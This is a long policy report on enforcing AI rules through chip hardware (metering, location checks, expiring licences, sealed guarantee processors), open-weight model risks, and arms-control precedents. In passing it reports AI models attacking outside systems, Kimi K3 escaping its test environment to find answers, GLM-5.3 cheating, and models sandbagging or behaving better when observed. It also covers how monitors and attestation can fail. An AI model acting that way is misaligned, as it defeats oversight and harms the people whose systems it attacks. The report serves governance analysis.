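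### Counting operations

A meter would record how much computation a chip performs. The H100 has counters that could do this, but they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, so an owner might be able to falsify them. A more secure design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Samar Ansari, who wrote the taxonomy, thinks 40,000 would be barely enough once each block also has defences against electrical attacks.

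To enforce a compute threshold, the regulator also has to know which chips worked on the same model, so that it can add up their operation counts. In a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations on 29,000 chips, each chip performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations. A chip that spent those 100 days forecasting the weather could record the same number.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server whose position is known. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so if the owner might have a private radio link, the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

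The owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. A 10-millisecond answer to a server in Singapore therefore shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A 40-millisecond answer could come from China or from a slow connection in Malaysia. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need an answer in under 2 milliseconds to rule China out, and ordinary network delays could take up most of that time.

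The check locates the key rather than the chip, so a smuggler who extracted the key could leave it in a cheap computer in Malaysia and use the chip in Shenzhen. The check also can't show who is using the chip, so it would miss a company in Beijing that rents chips in Malaysia. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken or in storage. Even so, location checks would be cheap. The taxonomy cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

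### Licences that run out

An operating licence is a signed message that a chip needs to keep working. In Petrie's design, the chip requests one by sending the issuer a random number. The issuer, which could first check that the owner had passed its last inspection, signs a licence containing that number and a usage allowance. The chip checks the signature against a public key built in at the factory, and reduces the allowance as it works. An allowance of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 29 days at full use. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops. In a version that the research organisation RAND has described, it instead slows to 1% of its normal performance. Each renewal uses a new random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

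If a licence limits the number of operations instead of days, the chip doesn't need a reliable clock. But a smuggled chip keeps its unused allowance in transit, whereas a licence with an end date would expire.

The regulator also has to choose how long licences last. If a developer with 29,000 H100s failed an inspection the day after renewing a 29-day licence, it could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations before the licence expired, nearly three times the European threshold. Daily licences would prevent most of this, but a one-day failure at the issuer could stop every chip that depended on it.

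If the issuer disappeared, chips, including those that hospitals and banks use, would stop working as their licences ran out. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license any chip that accepted it. The issuer couldn't fix this by choosing a new key, because Petrie's design puts the public key in memory that nobody can rewrite.

Several issuers could share the job. If a chip needed signatures from any three of five, a thief would have to steal three keys, and the chips would keep working if two issuers vanished. If each key has a 10% chance of being stolen during the chips' lifetime, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.9%. That chance would be much higher if all five issuers stored their keys with the same faulty software.

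### Limits on linking chips

Training a frontier model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so a government could limit their connections. The US Commerce Department once asked for comments on a proposal to restrict chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second outside an authorised group. At that speed, groups would need at least 200 seconds to exchange the 200 gigabytes of updates for a model with 100 billion weights. That would slow training severely if the groups had to exchange data every ten seconds. But INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was trained across several continents with an exchange only every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 200-second exchange would add about 9% to the training time.

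Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that governments should be able to pause large training runs worldwide, and they propose restricting chips to fixed groups as one tool. According to Ansari's taxonomy, even they consider the long-term usefulness of such limits increasingly questionable because distributed training is improving so quickly.

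### A second processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that could do all of these tasks. It puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a "guarantee processor". Everything going into or out of the chip passes through this second processor, which can count operations, encrypt data, sign statements about the work and, if its rules require it, block a job. Many devices could combine their records into one statement, for example that training a model took less than a given amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure.

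If sensors detect an attempt to open the case, the device erases its keys. It can also blow tiny fuses that destroy the chip. The circuits that do this are separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Firmware updates can change the rules, and a device stops working if it misses a required update, which might be due every three months. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the rules.

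One strong case is easier to protect than thousands of security blocks spread across a chip. But a flaw in the guarantee processor would expose everything. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the processor would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

### Could a chip check alignment?

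A chip could check whether a model was on an approved list. The regulator would publish a hash of each approved model's weights, and the chip would refuse to run any large model whose hash wasn't listed. This would help with fine-tuning, which takes too little compute for a cloud provider to notice easily. If a developer retrained an approved model to ignore its limits, the weights would change, and even a slight change would produce a different hash.

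However, the list would be only as reliable as the tests behind it. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, perfect attestation would still have confirmed that it was an unaltered copy.

Attestation can also cover the software around a model, such as a monitor or the filters that the institute had turned off. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt a model so that only approved devices can decrypt it, and only with its safeguards in place. This would be a strong defence against misuse, because a customer could not remove the filters. It would also help to contain a misaligned agent by ensuring that a monitor recorded its actions. But a chip can't detect what is at the other end of a network cable, so it can't distinguish a command to delete a test database from a command to delete a bank's database.

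A flexHEG could also run an alignment test and sign the score, which would prove that the developer had tested the version on sale and hadn't invented the result. The score would not show whether the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. A developer might also deliberately train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to this a very difficult open problem, and suggest that the device might verify that no such training took place. That wouldn't help if ordinary training had taught the model to behave better when observed, because there would be no forbidden training to detect.

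An approved list would also be awkward for research. Each training step changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a developer can't seek approval for every version. The rule would have to let developers train and test unapproved models but require approval before deploying them. A chip performs much the same arithmetic in both testing and deployment, so inspectors would still need to visit the company and read its logs to tell testing from deployment.

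### How ready is the technology?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms, with different ratings for the simple and more secure versions of some. The table shows the mechanisms that matter most here.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records, power monitoring, physical inspections | Deployable now |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Attestation based on existing commercial features | Near-term |
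| Attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Needs research |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research |
| Off-switches and licences enforced by the chip | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | Needs research |
| Limits on linking, built into the chip | Speculative |
| Training that needs several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no fundamental research. One rated "needs research" is plausible but has no working prototype, and one rated "speculative" has no clear route to becoming a product. Ansari based the ratings on published work from 2022 to 2026 and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so the ratings could be too low for any mechanism a chip company has built but not announced.

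Everything in the deployable category works without a special chip. The taxonomy cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work began in January 2027, metering would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

*Beyond Training*, Ansari's September taxonomy, covers 20 mechanisms for supervising models as they run and finds none adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production, though not necessarily in a form a regulator could rely on. A second rater independently scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. One of those two was monitoring a model's chain of thought, which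 is among the main ways of catching misalignment.

### What Congress and Nvidia have done

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that by December 9 the House had put the act into the final version of its annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass new export controls within days.

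The act may not change the chips much. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's March text, which gives the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, so a chip might need no new function. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and that advance notice would give a smuggler time to prepare. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. The March text covers only chips abroad or on their way there, and only to detect smuggling, so it would not affect an American developer that trained a misaligned model at home.

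The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Such a licence would be much closer to what an alignment rule needs if it depended on how the owner's models behaved.

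Nvidia already sells chips with a partial version of location checking. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring program that had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the program for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The program judges location partly from communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. It can also check a chip's integrity cryptographically, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

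Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. A smuggler has no reason to install it, so it mainly lets honest customers prove where their chips are. Investigators could then concentrate on the chips that remain unaccounted for.

### Tampering

The owner of a chip can open it, heat it, disturb its power supply or look for bugs in its software. Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if breaking it would cost a company or criminal group more than obeying the rules, and if a state that broke it would leave evidence.

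The cost of disabling the controls depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the work for each chip. Suppose a laboratory could disable the controls on one chip for $10,000 and a day's work. Doing the same to 29,000 chips would take $290 million and, with one team, about 79 years. A large state could hire enough teams, but it would struggle to hide the effort. A software flaw or a back door added at the factory is much worse, because an attacker can use the same one on every chip. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips to look for physical changes, but an attack through a software flaw might not leave any.

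### Back doors and off-switches

Nvidia's main objection is that any off-switch is a security risk. In August 2025 it denied that its chips had any "kill switches and backdoors" and argued that they never should, because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

Petrie and colleagues would publish their design for anyone to examine. That would avoid secrecy, but the off-switch could still have a flaw. An attacker could also stop the chips by keeping the licence issuer offline until the chips' allowances ran out. Longer licences, and letting chips run at reduced speed after expiry, would limit the damage but also make withholding a licence a weaker penalty. A location check is less risky because an attacker who abused it would learn where the chip was but could not turn it off.

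Foreign buyers have a further reason to object, since their data centres would depend on another government's permission. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible back doors, according to Vietnam Star. Requiring signatures from several countries would prevent any one government from shutting the chips down alone. But it would also keep the United States from acting alone against smugglers, and acting against smugglers is why many American lawmakers want controls on chips.

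### Surveillance

Records of what chips do could expose a company's training methods or a customer's private data. The usual reply is that the hardware can process the details itself and report only a conclusion, such as which country a chip is in or whether a threshold was exceeded. This works well for narrow questions. For example, a country-level location check would reveal little more to officials than an honest shipping record would.

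Answering questions about alignment requires much more detail. To find out why an AI agent broke into another company's computers, an investigator has to read logs of what the agent did, which may contain customers' files. A government could require chips to keep such logs encrypted and let officials open them only after an incident and with a court's approval, though someone would still have to hold the decryption keys.

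### Old chips and foreign chips

No new mechanism can be built into chips that companies have already bought. Software can add location checks to chips such as the H100, which has the necessary keys, but it can't add a tamper-proof meter. Supporters reply that old chips will matter less as companies buy faster ones. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year, the chips in use today would provide about 1% of it in four years. But they could still do everything they can do now, and better training methods would let them do more.

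Chips from other makers are a smaller gap at present, because Huawei produces only a few per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. But an American off-switch would give foreign customers a reason to buy from Huawei, and the gap would grow if they did. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI. They could not control a model that runs on a few older chips, and anyone who obtained its weights could run it without a licence.

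## What can be enforced once a model's weights are public?

If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American letter of June 2026 would have stopped the company's own service but not the copies on other people's computers.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. The developer can publish a corrected version later, but it can't make anyone switch.

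A model trained to refuse dangerous requests keeps that training when its weights are copied, but anyone with a copy can train it further, which is often an easy way to remove the refusals. Some models also have weak safeguards to begin with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, tested a model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI published in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the UK AI Security Institute also met little resistance from other recent open-weight models.

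Published models can also misbehave when nobody has tampered with them. In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got out of its test environment and found the test answers online, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also violated instructions. Closed models did worse things that summer. But Anthropic could replace Mythos 5 with a version that attacked outsiders far less often in simulations, whereas existing copies of Kimi K3 will behave as they do now for as long as people use them.

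Legal responsibility can also become unclear. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%. A company could therefore fine-tune a published model to remove its limits without taking on the duties of a provider.

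Leaked or stolen weights cause the same problem. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within two weeks someone had posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. A spy agency that stole a model would probably keep quiet about it, so officials might not know a copy existed.

Even if a model's weights are secure, a rival can copy much of its ability by training a new model on its answers. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of using an Anthropic model this way to build Kimi K3, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

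### How long open-weight models take to catch up

A rule that binds only the developers of closed models still gives governments time, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by counting back from an open-weight model's release to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of general ability. Epoch AI has a similar index and another for hacking, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to measure the gap.

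| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, on December 1 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, in October | 6 to 7 months |
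| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, released in June | 4 to 7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro appears twice because the gap keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out. The true gap may be wider than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison based on 17 benchmarks, estimated the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. In hacking, however, the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that the UK institute measured through most of 2025.

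The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. On November 4, 145 days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI tested both models on three simulated company networks and found that they performed comparably (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to mean much. Neither could break into the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

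The simulated networks had no human defenders, so a well-protected company might have stopped both models. But the American order, which lasted 19 days, would have kept this level of hacking ability from foreigners for less than five months even if it had stayed in force. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

The gap also limits how long a government can usefully spend reviewing closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the general ability of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. If a 60-day review had delayed Fable 5.1, it would have reached the public only four days before an open-weight model of similar ability. This assumes that Moonshot would have progressed just as fast without Fable 5.1 to study. If Chinese developers do learn from closed models' answers, delaying those models would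 delay the developers' own models too.

### Acting before publication

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so the best time to act is before release. Moonshot did this voluntarily with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company saw the model's hacking ability rise during the later stages of training, although it had not set out to teach hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. For the public version, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

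Moonshot measured the effect of removing the security material by asking the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each task. It solved 90.5% of the tasks with the material left in, and the published version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but eliminated only about a sixth of the model's gain over K3. The UK institute tested the published version, so Kimi matched Mythos 5 even after the cuts.

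Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to advance what AI can do in hacking, and that its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a reasonable principle for one company, since an attacker gains less from a model that is worse than what is already on sale. It would be a weak legal standard, because it would allow open-weight models to become as dangerous as closed ones after a three-month wait, even though only the closed ones come with monitoring.

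Removing data may work better for specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that a model trained without material about dangerous biology withstood a large amount of further training meant to teach it that material. Hacking skill is harder to remove because it builds on ordinary programming skill. Alignment is harder still to achieve by removing data, because there is no obvious set of documents to delete that would stop an agent from exceeding its authorisation.

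A regulator could also test a model after its launch but before its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service from July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that British and American evaluators ran while Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. A law could extend the time between launch and publication to 60 days and forbid publication if the model failed. But UK AISI and CAISI had no power over Moonshot, which answers to the Chinese government.

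The United States has not imposed such a rule on its own developers either. The federal government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves out open models. If so, officials review only models that could still be withdrawn after a mistake.

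### Hosting sites, cloud providers and business users

After a model's weights are published, a government can still regulate the companies that distribute and run it. For example, anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face. An American court could order the site to remove the model, which would stop casual downloads, but Chinese websites and file-sharing networks could still offer the same files. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. At one byte per weight, it takes up 2,800 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over six hours.

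Running the model is harder than downloading it. The weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At the chip's launch price, these would have cost about $1.2 million. Most people who want to use a model this large will therefore pay a hosting company to run it.

A government could give hosting companies the duties of a closed developer, including testing each model, filtering requests, keeping logs and cutting off customers who break the rules. Hosting companies know which model they are running, but a provider that only rents out chips usually doesn't, so a criminal could rent 35 chips and load the model himself. To stop that, the provider would have to check its customers' identities or inspect their software.

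Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The published weights are a poor one, because American export law generally excludes information that anyone can freely obtain, and even the Biden-era controls on weights exempted open-weight models. Officials can still withhold chips, as they do from China, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad starts at about 760 H100s, enough to hold 21 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A limit low enough to cover one copy would also cover many university clusters, and smaller models will probably match Kimi soon.

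Rules for businesses that use open-weight models would do more to promote the use of aligned AI than to prevent crime, because criminals would ignore them. A bank doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so it would probably obey a law that required it to use tested models, log what its agents do and have a person approve risky actions. An inspector could check that the bank's weights match the tested version. Developers can also set conditions in their licences, though criminals would ignore those too. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes that model's licence as restrictive.

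Rules that covered 99% of use could prevent most of the ordinary damage, such as deleted records, but could still leave a disaster likely. If 1,000 users were not covered, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster through malice or carelessness, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 63%.

### Resilience

Some researchers conclude that governments should put more effort into limiting the damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they want to make it central. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that restrictions on who may have powerful AI are hard to enforce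 and leave society exposed when they fail.

Open-weight models are the best evidence for this view. A hospital with offline backups can recover from an AI agent's attack whether a criminal ordered it or the agent acted on its own, and regardless of which country the model came from. The hospital can make those backups without first establishing whether the model is aligned.

Enforcement can give people time to build these defences. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About four months after Mythos Preview appeared, Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3, which can also build such attacks by itself. A restriction that works for only a few months can therefore be worthwhile if people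 use those months to repair their systems.

Supporters of open models add that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models. A company can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and no developer can change the model or take it away. According to an article in Lawfare, the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to its customers after the June shutdown so that they could "control their fate". Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

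Publishing a model's weights can also help with alignment. When Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model, the three teams that found it had the weights and the training data. Publication gives every researcher the weights, though usually not the data, and the developer can't censor their findings. But if researchers find something alarming, nobody can withdraw the model.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

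An experiment with the Firefox browser supports Papadatos. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in its source code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 these fixes, and it worked out how to attack the versions that people were still using. It succeeded against six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. Mozilla can respond by shipping its updates faster, but updates take months to reach many hospital machines.

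If a model could help someone make a new disease, a lead of four to seven months over its open-weight equivalent would be too short to develop a vaccine, let alone vaccinate the world. Even Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, which was developed exceptionally fast, received its first authorisation only in December 2020, nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. A government would therefore have to prevent anyone, including developers in other countries, from publishing the weights of such a model.

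## How well were other dual-use technologies controlled?

Stopping everyone in the world from publishing a dangerous model would be ambitious, and governments have had mixed success controlling other dual-use technologies, meaning those with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They did fairly well with nuclear material and chemical weapons. They did badly with biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed in secret after promising not to, and with encryption software, which people copied.

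### Nuclear material

Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The hardest step in making a bomb is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrates on tracking those materials. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that each country reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories, and leave seals and cameras behind. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb.

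Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the agency's estimate of how much one bomb requires. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the form of uranium that can sustain an explosion) in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, the agency wants a 90% to 95% chance of detecting such a loss. Critics think a bomb could require only an eighth to a half of the agency's estimate.

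Suppose a store holds 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A government that wanted 8 kg could empty four cans, but inspectors would notice that with a quick check of every can. It could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 cans and replace the plutonium with another metal. Detecting the substitution takes a slower, more precise measurement, but inspectors don't have to measure every can this way. If they pick 14 at random, they have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 80.

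Measurement works less well for moving material. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity, within its margin of error. Inspectors use cameras and seals partly for this reason. Even so, Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity from a site under these inspections. The agency spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than a sixth of what the 29,000 H100 chips for a large training run would have cost at launch.

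### Countries that hid their programmes or left

For two decades, nuclear inspectors mainly checked the sites that governments had told them about. The negotiators who designed the inspections had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, and many governments had refused to let foreigners search their territory. Iraq took advantage of these limits and ran a secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other countries discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War.

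The failure in Iraq led to a new agreement called the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also swab surfaces and have a laboratory check for particles of enriched uranium, but they still depend on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. Each country decides whether to sign. In 2021, the protocol was in force alongside ordinary inspections in 132 countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had not yet ruled out secret nuclear activity in 60 of them.

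In North Korea, the inspectors did their job, but other governments failed to act effectively on the findings. The first inspections, in 1992, showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Years of negotiation followed, including a 1994 deal that froze its plutonium production for a time. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions, which hurt the economy but did not prevent five more tests.

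Iran shows how much inspections depend on politics. An opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites there in 2002. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to strict limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection. The United States left that deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then reduced its cooperation with inspectors and enriched uranium to levels close to weapons grade. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

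The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the IAEA has not returned to the bombed sites since, and in the latest quarter it inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Its last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60% enrichment, that stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is.

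Inspectors had also planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that same day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador replies that blaming his country for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). A new war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran is legally required to admit inspectors, but attacks on inspected sites give other governments a reason to question what they gain by declaring their own.

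Despite these failures, nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than people expected. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls President Kennedy's warning that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten ever have, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected eight more nuclear states by 1973. Four of the countries he listed (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built a bomb, but Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never did. Inspections don't fully explain this slow spread, since American military protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to want their own weapons.

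### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons and has 193 members. Each member must declare its chemical weapons, destroy them, and report factories that handle certain ingredients. One such ingredient, thiodiglycol, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit these factories to check whether the records, equipment and chemicals match what the country declared.

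A member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that inspectors can arrive on as little as 12 hours' notice and that the accused country can't refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's Executive Council can stop them. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. If inspectors find nothing, the accusing government looks foolish and may face an inspection in return.

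The main achievement of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the destruction of the 72,304 tonnes of weapons that its members declared. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. It helped that inspectors could watch the destruction and count the shells, and that most armies no longer thought chemical weapons were very useful.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it did not give up everything, and in April 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, killing more than 80 people. Routine visits to declared sites had not revealed what Syria had kept. Investigators established its responsibility using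 evidence from victims, witnesses and samples.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can refer a serious violation to the Security Council, but the only penalty it can impose itself is to suspend a country's rights. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspectors got real cooperation only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024.

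### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. Three full-time staff support the treaty. Its members promise not to make biological weapons, and they send each other annual reports about their laboratories and disease outbreaks.

Inspections would be difficult in any case. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small sample can become a large stock within days. The treaty therefore allows dangerous microbes in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. An inspector who found anthrax in a laboratory would still have to work out what the scientists wanted it for.

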